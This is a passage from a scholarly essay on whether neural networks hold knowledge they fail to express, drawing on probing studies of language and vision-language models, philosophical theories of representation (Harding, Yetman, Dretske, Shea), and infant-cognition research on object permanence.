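For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. When they asked the model whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" ranked five pairs correctly,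 and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it hadn't come up. The probe had a higher K than the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. How impressive this is depends on how many different wrong answers there were, since a random ranking would put the right answer above four wrong ones 20% of the time, but above 99 only 1% of the time.

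Gekhman and colleagues tried to keep the probe from adding knowledge by training it on other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, so it should have learned to read the model's own information about which answers are right. But it could also have learned what right answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like, and the model had no such training before it judged whether an answer was true. The researchers also tried only three external scores, although their definition requires the probe to beat every such score. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two in every case, which is why Llama's gap is small. A better question, or a little training in judging answers, might therefore reveal some of the knowledge that seems hidden in the other models.

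In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility without probes, which allowed them to include closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as encoded if the model usually supplied it when given the article's text up to that point, either alone or followed by a question. It counted as known if the model usually answered all four other questions about it correctly, two asking for the club and two for the band.

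GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would count as encoding 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and knowing 66% (0.9⁴). Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

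Tests that let models reason before answering provide better evidence. With reasoning, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. If reasoning only gave a model more chances to guess, encoding shouldn't matter so much, unless encoded facts were also easier to guess. Models were also worse at producing the answer when a question reversed the order in the article, but no worse at picking it from a list. This resembles Diamond's distinction between recalling where a toy is and recognising that it has turned up in the wrong place. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden in a model's activations may be knowledge the model can express only in the right context.

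### Seeing and answering

Models that answer questions about images usually combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into activations, with a language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their own encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth or finding the same point on two objects. Reading the answer directly from the encoder often worked well when the full model did little better than guessing. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found something similar in two small models. Probes on their encoders were at least 99.47% accurate on two simple tasks, one with circles and one with crossing lines, that models of this kind often failed.

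Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. They checked whether visual information degrades on its way through the model, and found that their probes did about as well at every layer as on the encoder. They then tested whether the wording of the question was the problem by training up to ten extra vectors to put before the prompt, which helped only a little. Finally, they trained one part of the model at a time. Training the language model helped most, and also reduced its tendency to give the answers it would have given without the image.

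These results suggest that the language model was failing to use information it had received. But the researcher's procedure for reading an answer from the encoder can do part of the task. If the procedure compares a reference point with four candidates and picks the closest match, it performs a step that the language model would otherwise have to perform. The language model may have had the information it needed but lacked the skill to combine it, in which case the extra training taught it something new.

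*DepthLM* used such training to teach image models to state distances in words. With only sparse labels and no change to the architecture, it more than doubled the accuracy of most advanced models. The researchers concluded that one of the main obstacles had been telling the model which pixel the question was about, and they solved this by marking the image. Identifying the pixel is separate from judging depth, so this part of the failure came from the task's extra demands.

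Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often such failures occur. They asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They passed each model's activations for the object through its output layer, which ranks words, and checked whether the right answer, such as "red", ranked above other colours. These activations come before the question in the input and can't draw on anything after them, so the question couldn't have given the answer away. A small classifier combined the rankings from all layers and, together with a test for whether the model had located the object, found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

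Because the classifier makes mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let m be the share of errors in which it finds no evidence, and n the share in which it finds none after they add noise to the object. If it reports no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is noisy, then:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − m/n

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies an n of about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The assumption could fail if the classifier relied on what the object was. A model that recognised a tyre might rank "rubber" highly without encoding anything about this tyre's material. Noise would hide the tyre too, so the calculation wouldn't detect this shortcut.

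Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, because extra attention should help more when there is something to find. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained. In some of these, the classifier may have been wrong, or attention may not have been the obstacle. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also improved accuracy without training, by highlighting parts of the image that the model's deeper layers already attended to. This method doesn't require anyone to mark the object first, so it is closer to something the model could do by itself.

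A question about a picture can also require knowledge that isn't in the picture. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many image models recall facts less well than the language models they contain. They argue that an image model must identify who or what is in the picture before it can recall anything about them. A probe could therefore read the identity, and a text question could bring out the fact, even though the model fails to connect the two.

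### An A-not-B task for language models

*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a test modelled on the infants' error. The researchers showed a language model between 3 and 25 multiple-choice questions with their answers, which were always A, and then asked a similar question whose answer was B. They compared the results with those from an ordinary set of examples, using 100 questions for each task. The table shows accuracy after 25 examples.

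| Model | Maths: ordinary | Maths: always A | Common sense: ordinary | Common sense: always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% | 6% | 92% | 62% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% | 24% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% | 28% | 94% | 92% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 83.3%, is Llama3-8b's fall from 36% to 6% in maths. This is poor evidence that the model had the answers and failed to give them. Each question had only two options, so 36% is below what guessing would score. The same model's fall from 92% to 62% on common sense is more convincing, because it could clearly answer most of those questions when the examples were mixed.

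Qwen1.5-7b got better at maths when the answer was always A, which Han and colleagues attribute to a bias between the letters A and B. Its accuracy usually fell when they used other letters. Llama3-8b did somewhat better when asked to explain its reasoning, but it still got only 18% of the maths questions right after 25 examples.

The likeness to infants is limited. An infant sees the toy go to B, whereas a model has to work out that B is correct. When the answer is uncertain, relying on the pattern may be reasonable. For example, a question alone might give odds of 9 to 1 for B. After 3 answers of A in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities, gives odds of 4 to 1 for another A, so B is still more likely. After 25, it gives odds of 26 to 1, so A is more likely. This would explain why the error is more common in maths than in easier subjects, and why it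 becomes more common with more examples. Among infants, extra trials at A make surprisingly little difference. The examples also stay in the model's input, so nothing fades during a delay. The model didn't produce the earlier answers itself, and in this respect it resembles the infants who made the error after only watching an adult find the toy at A.

Han and colleagues say that adults resist the error, but they tested only four students, two in each condition. All four models are from 2024 or earlier. The larger ones were less affected on average, which suggests that effects will be smaller in more capable models. But if the pattern is useful evidence, even a very capable model should sometimes follow it when the question is hard enough.

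### Should a failure count against competence?

Millière and Rathkopf argue that when a language model succeeds, researchers look for a shortcut that might explain the success, but when it fails, they often conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight. They also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's ability just because it works differently from a human's. In an earlier chapter, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière notes that some people have used the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models' successes as irrelevant to linguistics, and argues that this may be premature.

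On their account, an auxiliary demand must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the ability under test. Asking a model which sentence is more grammatical meets both conditions. A demand can also be heavier for models than for people, or the reverse, when the two are tested differently. In one study, people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and training. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

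A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat an internal step before answering. Given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars, it had to decide whether "the jars" or "the glow sticks" were too big. With few repetitions it favoured the jars, and with more it favoured the glow sticks, the correct answer. In other cases, one process interferes with another. Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) can develop a general method while memorised answers still cause errors. This is close to Diamond's view that infants can remember where the toy is but still reach to A out of habit.

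The danger is that someone can always blame a failure on another demand of the task. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters, such as applying the change from ABC to ABE to another string. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the new version required counting positions, which the models did badly. This may be correct, but they offered the explanation after the failure. If counting is part of following an analogy in an unfamiliar order, it belongs to the ability being tested and isn't an auxiliary demand.

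### How to test the claim

The counting explanation makes testable predictions. If researchers number the letters, models should solve the shuffled puzzles about as well as the ordinary ones. Models that count better should also lose less accuracy when the alphabet changes. If a model counts perfectly and still fails, counting can't explain the failure. Researchers should specify the demand and these predictions before they run the test, so that they can't choose an explanation to fit the result.

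If help only removes an obstacle, it should work mainly where there is independent evidence that the model had the answer, as extra attention did for Veikherman's image models and reasoning did for Calderon's encoded facts. Help that works equally well with or without such evidence is probably supplying the answer or making lucky guesses more likely.

Extra training is harder to judge because it can both teach a model new information and bring out information it already had. To separate the two, one could train a model to report colours and then test it on shapes, or train it on some facts and test it on unrelated ones. If the model improved on the untrained material, that would suggest it had learned to express what it already had. The number of training examples matters too, since a model that already has the information should need far fewer than one that has to learn it.

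The most direct test would combine help with the causal methods described earlier. Suppose a probe finds "red" in a model that answers "green", and marking the traffic light makes the model answer "red". Researchers could then erase the information the probe read, or replace it with the corresponding activations for a yellow light, and mark the traffic light again. If the model answered "yellow" after the replacement, the help would have led it to use the information the probe found. If it still answered "red" after either change, the correct answer must have come from somewhere else, and the probe's success would not show that the model had held that answer without giving it.

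## Must information be used to count as a representation?

Someone who decodes "red" from a model that answers "green" may say that the model represents the light as red. In machine learning, a representation is often any set of activations inside a network. Philosophers usually use the word more strictly, for an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. They disagree about whether a state can do this if nothing uses it.

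The simplest test case is the unit described earlier, in a network that names animals. Suppose its activation is 1 when the animal faces left and 0 when it faces right. All its outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the rest of the network. Whether it represents the direction depends on what a representation is.

### Carried, usable or used

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish three levels at which researchers use the word "representation". At the first level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At the third, the state must affect what the system does. They regard these levels as tools for different purposes and don't rank them. In their informal poll at a neuroscience conference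 in 2024, some researchers placed their published work at a lower level than their thinking, but none did the reverse.

At the first level, the idle unit is a representation. So is a person's heart rate, because it carries information about how excited the person is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense when it contrasts information that is "merely represented" with information that later computation uses. This broad meaning lets engineers compare networks without first settling a philosophical question. For example, they can ask whether a layer keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest.

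A standard measure of the information a state carries is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here R is the internal state, z is the property, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the animals face left, H(z) is 1 bit. The idle unit always matches the direction, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the unit matched the direction only 90% of the time, with errors equally common for left-facing and right-facing animals, the remaining uncertainty would be −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. A unit that was wrong 90% of the time would carry the same amount of information, because anyone who knew this could reverse its readings.

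The first level therefore provides no way to identify misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches to the left for an object on the right, so their visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, even though it carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.

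At the second level, the answer depends on what "usable" means. The idle unit's activation is in a form that a later unit could easily use, but no connection carries it to such a unit. Baker and colleagues discuss both form and access, and acknowledge that access already involves ideas from the third level. Further training could supply the connection. Standard training methods adjust a weight in proportion to the activation it carries multiplied by an error signal from the unit it feeds. This product can be nonzero even when the weight is zero, so the weight could begin to grow if the network had to learn a task that depended on direction.

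This level suits an engineer who wants to train an existing network for a new task, since it only requires the information to be present in a convenient form. It also allows for error, because it takes the system's goals into account. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responds to the outlet as it does to faces, one could say at the first level that it correctly represents "a face or something like a face". But if the area's task is to find other people, the response is a mistake. The researcher, however, has to decide what the system's goals are and what kind of decoder it could have. An encrypted file, for example, represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

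At the third level, the idle unit represents nothing, because this level is for explaining what a system actually does. When someone judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, their nervous system also carries information about individual dots, but a researcher needs only the states that contribute to the judgement to explain it. If the task were to follow a single dot, different states would count, so a state may fail to count as a representation only because of the task the researcher chose.

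An effect on behaviour doesn't settle exactly what a state represents, either. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and helps the frog catch prey. They still debate whether its activity represents food or just small moving objects.

### Why require use?

Information alone leaves it unclear what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse has caused an error, or it might represent "dogs, or horses in poor light", in which case there is no error. Its correlations fit both descriptions. Similarly, an animal that faces left has its head to the left of its tail, so the idle unit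 tracks both properties equally well. If a later unit used the activation to predict where the animal would go next, that would be a reason to prefer one description. Since nothing uses it, only the researcher's choice of label favours either.

In books published in 1981 and 1988, Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of information and function. He defined information so that smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on this definition, misrepresentation is impossible if representing something is the same as carrying information about it. A state can be in error only if it has the function of indicating something and fails, like a fuel gauge stuck on full. People give fuel gauges their function, but Dretske proposed that an animal's internal states can acquire functions through learning. Suppose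 a state in a rat's brain indicates a certain sound. If food regularly follows the sound, the state may come to control the rat's movements because it indicates the sound, and indicating the sound then becomes its function.

The idle unit controls nothing, so it has acquired no such function. A feature left over from an earlier stage of training is a harder case, because it might keep a function it acquired when the network relied on it. Rofin and colleagues' method could help here, since they recommend explaining features by how training formed them as well as by what they do in the finished network. A feature that developed because later predictions drew on it has something like a function in Dretske's sense, but one that is only a by-product of weights shared across positions has no such function at the position where the probe finds it.

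Wu (2026) objects in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that Dretske's account of learning assumes a system already organised to respond to the indicator. If so, Dretske hasn't explained how representation first arises, but learning and use could still determine which states represent what.

William Ramsey is stricter than Dretske and requires a representation to do a job that only a representation could do. A motion-sensing lamp contains a switch that closes when someone walks past. The switch helps turn on the light, but we can explain the light completely without saying that the switch stands for a person. Ramsey complained in 2017 that researchers had come to call almost anything between a network's input and its output a representation, which he wrote turns the representational theory of mind into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

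Artiga (2026) contrasts strict views like Ramsey's with liberal ones, on which even a detector can be a representation. A detector in this sense responds to a very specific stimulus and has a particular effect downstream. The idle unit has no effect, so it isn't even a detector. More recently, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have argued that the evidence for a representation should include how later computation uses the state (summarised in Sprevak and Fallon, *Intro to the Symposium*).

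Nicholas Shea bases his account of representation on its role in explaining behavior, writing in a 2018 book that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior". A squirrel may reach a bird feeder by many routes, with different muscle movements each time. If it has internal states that represent its goal and the layout of its surroundings, one explanation covers all of them. On Shea's account, a state represents something if the information it carries helps to explain how the system performs a task that natural selection or learning has shaped it to perform. The information in the idle unit does not help to explain how the network succeeds at naming animals.

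Rosa Cao argued in a 2022 paper that changing a representation should change later behaviour in ways that fit what it is supposed to represent. This excludes a state if altering it merely disrupts behaviour. In the workshop slides *What are representations for?* (2022), Cao also asks what we want the notion of representation for in a given context. If we want it to explain behaviour, as Shea does, the idle unit contributes nothing, but people may want the notion for something else.

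### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned ideas like these into tests for language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. A task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is.

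A successful probe meets the information criterion. To test for use, the researcher alters the activations so that every suitable probe becomes less certain about the property, while the results of probes for other properties stay almost the same. For example, a probe that gives "singular" a probability of 95% has an entropy of 0.29 bits, which rises to 1 bit if the alteration lowers the probability to 50%.

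If a model uses information about a property, removing that information should cause errors related to that property. After the words "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes both probabilities to 50%, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output has changed but the likely verb is still singular, so the change isn't evidence that the model was using that information.

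To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that probes decode the correct value, then checks whether the output improves. In a hypothetical example from Harding, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

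The idle unit meets only the information criterion, because the network doesn't use its activation and correcting a wrong activation could never improve the network's answer. A feature that affects another output but not the naming of animals would meet the criteria for one task and not the other. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, but suggests that people who study language models could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

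### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions for a state to count as a representation of a feature. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit this information. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state also plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman compares such a state to a map of Toronto. Someone who can navigate with the map can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk can't.

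The idle unit meets the first condition and fails the last two, but its status on the second is less obvious. Yetman argues that if a carefully chosen simple probe can read some information, the network can use it too, because the network can learn anything that such a probe can. However powerful the network is, none of its later calculations receives the idle unit's activation, so the unit is a counterexample unless "can" includes what the network could do after more training.

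Yetman proposes that any state meeting all four conditions is a representation, and leaves open whether a state that fails one could also be a representation. Yetman sometimes draws a stronger conclusion, however. A map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but Yetman concludes that the map doesn't represent the ink, because someone who navigates with the map does nothing related to the ink. This follows only if the map must play a role in behaviour related to the ink in order to represent it.

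Yetman objects to Harding's account on two main grounds. First, Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and how they make every other journey in the city. If we could say only that they have a map for one journey, we would explain much less. This objection is less serious than it seems, because Harding's definition of a task is broad enough to include every journey in Toronto. Yetman's own account also has this problem, because whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment, as Yetman acknowledges.

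Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, which Harding includes because errors in a representation help to explain failures. Yetman replies that someone who aligns the compass backwards on an accurate map will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about every other street. So accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and both maps meet that requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant for its purposes, but still requires that a representation be used.

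### Information that is waiting for a use

Requiring that information actually be used seems too strict for memory. Someone who memorises a phone number and never calls it still seems to remember it. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound, without knowing what it means. At first, the memory makes little difference to how the person responds to speakers of the language. Once the person learns the language, the memory can help them respond to what the phrase means. To explain how the person learned, a psychologist may need to refer to the memory as it existed before it had that effect.

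One reply is to count effects inside the system as use. Baker and colleagues point out that neurons may hold information in working memory that turns out not to affect any action, but the memory system is still using it. Another reply is to require only that the state would affect behaviour in the right circumstances. The person would dial the number if they needed to make the call, even if they never do. Either reply counts the phone number as a representation but not the idle unit, because no part of the network maintains or retrieves the unit's activation, and no photograph could make the network respond to it. The foreign phrase is more like the idle unit, because the person has to learn something before its meaning can affect what they do. But they can already repeat the phrase aloud, so the memory isn't completely idle.

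Cao's slides describe what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls decoupled representations, which are states that track something in the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. For example, knowing that a shop closes at six might affect when someone leaves home or what they tell a friend, or it might affect nothing that day. An experiment on one behaviour could easily miss the effect of such a state.

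This is a serious problem for experiments on real networks, because a feature that seems to do nothing may serve an input that nobody has tried, such as a photograph in which a tree hides the animal's head. That possibility is a reason to doubt that a particular feature is unused, but it doesn't support counting unused information as a representation. The idle unit's zero weights leave no doubt that it is unused.

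The idle unit is only weakly comparable to a map in a locked drawer, which represents a city even if nobody ever looks at it. Somebody made the map to represent the city, and people share conventions for reading it, whereas nobody made the unit to stand for anything and the network has no convention for reading it. Sprevak and Fallon warn that many difficulties arise when people apply assumptions about external representations, such as maps and written language, to states inside brains or AI systems.

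### Monitoring, explaining and steering

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan treats a system's internal states as real but takes a pragmatic view of their content. On a view like this, people who agree about every weight and activation in a network may describe what it represents differently because they want the description for different purposes.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a system uses the information it carries. A falling barometer helps a sailor predict a storm, though it has no effect on the weather. Similarly, someone who monitors the animal-naming network could learn from the idle unit which way each animal faces. Baker and colleagues call a person or device in this position an external user. Their examples include a security system that identifies people by recordings of their brain activity, whatever role that activity has in the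 brain.

A monitor needs a correlation that holds when conditions change. Yetman describes a study in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on activations from the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but did much worse on negated versions of the statements, sometimes worse than chance. A monitor that relied on them to detect falsehoods would have failed on negated statements. A feature the model uses may be a safer choice, because further training is probably less likely to disrupt it than an unused one. But use doesn't guarantee stability, because a network can learn to do the same task another way.

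The idle unit is excellent evidence of what is in the photograph, but it doesn't show how the network will act on that information. If researchers want a monitor to predict a model's behaviour, they must check its readings against that behaviour as well as against the property they trained the probe to detect.

Steering requires use, since adding any amount to the idle unit's activation would change nothing. Explaining behaviour also requires use, but finding that an intervention affects the output isn't enough to explain it. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which zebra finches' singing broke down immediately when researchers suddenly silenced a brain region involved in song, but recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits further along, so its immediate effect didn't reliably show what the region normally contributes. Hu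 and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks claims about features on six levels, with successful predictions of this kind at the top. The two lowest levels require only that a decoder can recover the feature from the activations. The idle unit meets these, but it cannot meet the fifth, which requires that changing the feature changes behaviour.

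Researchers go wrong when they establish a weak claim and then draw conclusions that need a strong one. Landau and Keren find this mistake in a recent argument that different AI models develop similar representations because they are all coming to reflect the same reality. The evidence is that the models' activations are organised in similar ways, which doesn't show what the activations represent. A 2026 follow-up study by Gröger and colleagues found that chance similarities also become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared.

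Calling the idle unit a representation is harmless if the word means only that a probe can read the animal's direction from it. But it would be a mistake to cite the unit when explaining how the network recognises a dog.

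## Would an unused feature meet the standards by which infants are credited with concepts?

Looking longer at an impossible event is a behaviour, so the information behind it already guides what the infant does. The unused unit in the animal-naming network does not affect the network's output, and researchers know what it tracks only because a probe can read it. The closest equivalent to a probe in infant research is a program that reads information from an infant's brain activity.

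### Reading infants' brain activity

In 2003, Jordy Kaufman, Gergely Csibra and Mark Johnson measured brain activity in 6-month-olds while an object was out of sight. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through scalp sensors, and examined the gamma band, a range of fast rhythms. The Centre for Brain and Cognitive Development's *ERP Changing Things* describes how infants watched a train disappear into a tunnel. Gamma activity increased as the tunnel covered the train, and increased further when the tunnel lifted to show nothing underneath.

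*Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others* cites a comparison in which gamma activity was higher when an object went out of sight behind something than when the object disintegrated first, which suggests that the activity isn't just a response to something disappearing. *Oscillatory Activity in the Infant Brain and the Representation of Small Numbers* reports more gamma activity while two objects were hidden than while one was, although the display looked the same in both cases. This increase was further back on the head than in the earlier work, so the studies may not all have measured the same process.

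These results suggest that an infant's brain responds differently depending on what is out of sight. However, a rise in gamma activity doesn't show what the infant remembers about the object, and it could partly reflect attention. If the extra activity at the empty tunnel was a response to the missing train, the brain must also have compared what the infant saw with some trace of the train, which would already be a use of that information.

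Later studies come closer to probing. *Decoding the infant mind* (Emberson, Zinszer and colleagues, 2017) averaged patterns of brain activity across all the infants but one and used them to decode the remaining infant's activity. *Visual category representations in the infant brain* trained a classifier on EEG from 40 infants who saw pictures of toys, bodies, houses and faces. In *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain*, a classifier could identify which picture 12- to 15-month-olds were seeing within half a second of its appearance, but the infants' brain activity did not linearly separate animals from bodies.

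In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of 101 two-month-olds who had looked at pictures of 12 kinds of thing, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. Without training a classifier, they measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of pictures, then tested whether responses to animate things resembled one another more than they resembled responses to inanimate things. In a visual area on the underside of the brain, the correlation with this grouping was 0.20 at 2 months, 0.55 at 9 months and 0.66 in adults (1 would be perfect), after adjusting for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. According to O'Doherty and colleagues, infants' looking doesn't reveal sensitivity to this kind of grouping until about 10 months.

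Information about animals therefore seems to be present in the brain some eight months before it shows in infants' looking behaviour. It could be an infant counterpart of an unused feature, but the study can't rule out that the brain already uses it for something looking experiments don't measure, such as learning to recognise new things. The grouping also doesn't show that infants understand what animals are. Activations from an image-recognition network matched the infants' brain responses better after training than before, so visual features that help to sort pictures may be enough to produce the grouping.

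### Does the brain use what a classifier reads?

Many neuroscientists take successful decoding as strong evidence that the brain represents the decoded information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. The dictum's appeal comes from the idea that neurons combine their inputs much as a linear classifier does, so whatever the classifier can decode should be available to other neurons.

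Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use almost any difference between two sets of scans, whether or not the brain uses it. In one study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early visual area, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, a region specialised for motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys showed that certain regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but a classifier couldn't decode this from scans of the same regions.

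Comparing the classifier with behaviour helps. In a study of people judging shapes, two visual areas contained readable information about the shapes' category, but this information was clearer on trials that people got right in only one of them. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this inconclusive, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They want a psychological model that predicts details of behaviour from how brain responses are arranged. For example, people take longer to categorise a picture when the brain's response to it lies close to a classifier's boundary between two categories. De Brigard's *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also challenges the step from decoding to representation.

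Part of this criticism doesn't apply to artificial networks. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so a classifier may pick up quirks of the measurement that no neuron could detect. In a network, researchers can read the exact numbers that the next layer receives. But a probe, like a brain classifier, can exploit any difference in its data, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers therefore still have to test for use by changing those numbers, which they can't do in an infant's brain.

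### What psychologists require

Elizabeth Spelke, Baillargeon and Susan Carey credit infants with early knowledge of objects because infants' looking fits the same expectations in many situations, including the rotating screen and the toy retrieved from the wrong place. The more of these results one piece of knowledge explains, the less plausible it is that each has its own perceptual cause. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey also argues that the infant's concept of an object can't be reduced to how things look, and that it supports inferences, for example about how many objects are behind a screen.

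In practice, infants generalise unevenly. In 2001, Susan Hespos and Baillargeon reported that infants of about 4½ months looked longer when a tall object disappeared behind a screen too short to hide it. When the object disappeared into a container that was too short, infants didn't look longer until about 7½ months. In a passage that Munakata and colleagues quote, Baillargeon explains such patterns by proposing that infants start with an "all-or-none concept that captures the essence of the phenomenon" and learn the details later. A critic could reply that infants who need three more months to apply the idea to containers had at first learned something about screens rather than about objects in general.

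Haith objected that psychologists should rule out perceptual explanations before they credit infants with reasoning. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, partly support this caution. They let 6-month-olds get used to an object, then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time rose in both cases and didn't distinguish between them, but infants' looks towards another person did. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the cause of longer looking as still hotly debated. Perceptual explanations aside, it is also unclear whether longer looking shows only that infants noticed a surprise, or also that they wanted to explore it.

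A looking experiment can also teach infants part of what it tests. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that infants build a representation of an event as they get used to it, which lets them form expectations about similar events. An expectation formed during the experiment is weaker evidence of a general concept than one the infant already had. Probing has a similar problem when the probe learns the answers during its own training.

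In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge that works only inside one procedure from knowledge that other procedures can use. In one experiment, she asked children to draw a man who doesn't exist. Children of about 5 mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left one out. Children of about 9 also added parts from other things, such as wings. The younger children had a good routine for drawing a man, but they seemed unable to interrupt it to insert something from another drawing. Similarly, an infant's knowledge that a hidden object still exists might at first be available only to the process that controls looking, and not to the one that controls reaching.

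Munakata and colleagues treat knowledge as graded, so they reject the question of whether an infant simply has or lacks a concept. On their view, researchers should instead report how strong the infant's information is and which tasks it can support. This view fits the evidence from infants well, but it gives no threshold for when a representation is strong enough to count as a concept.

### Free combination and general inference

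The philosopher Gareth Evans set a demanding test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), now called the generality constraint. For example, someone who can think that Fido is hungry and that Tom is asleep must also be able to think that Fido is asleep and that Tom is hungry. By this test, someone who could think of hunger only in connection with Fido wouldn't have the concept of hunger.

The infants who responded to an object's height behind screens but not in containers seem to fail this test, because they couldn't combine "too tall" with "inside". Peter Carruthers has defended a weaker version of the constraint, which requires a concept to combine with some other concepts rather than all of them. The infants might pass that version.

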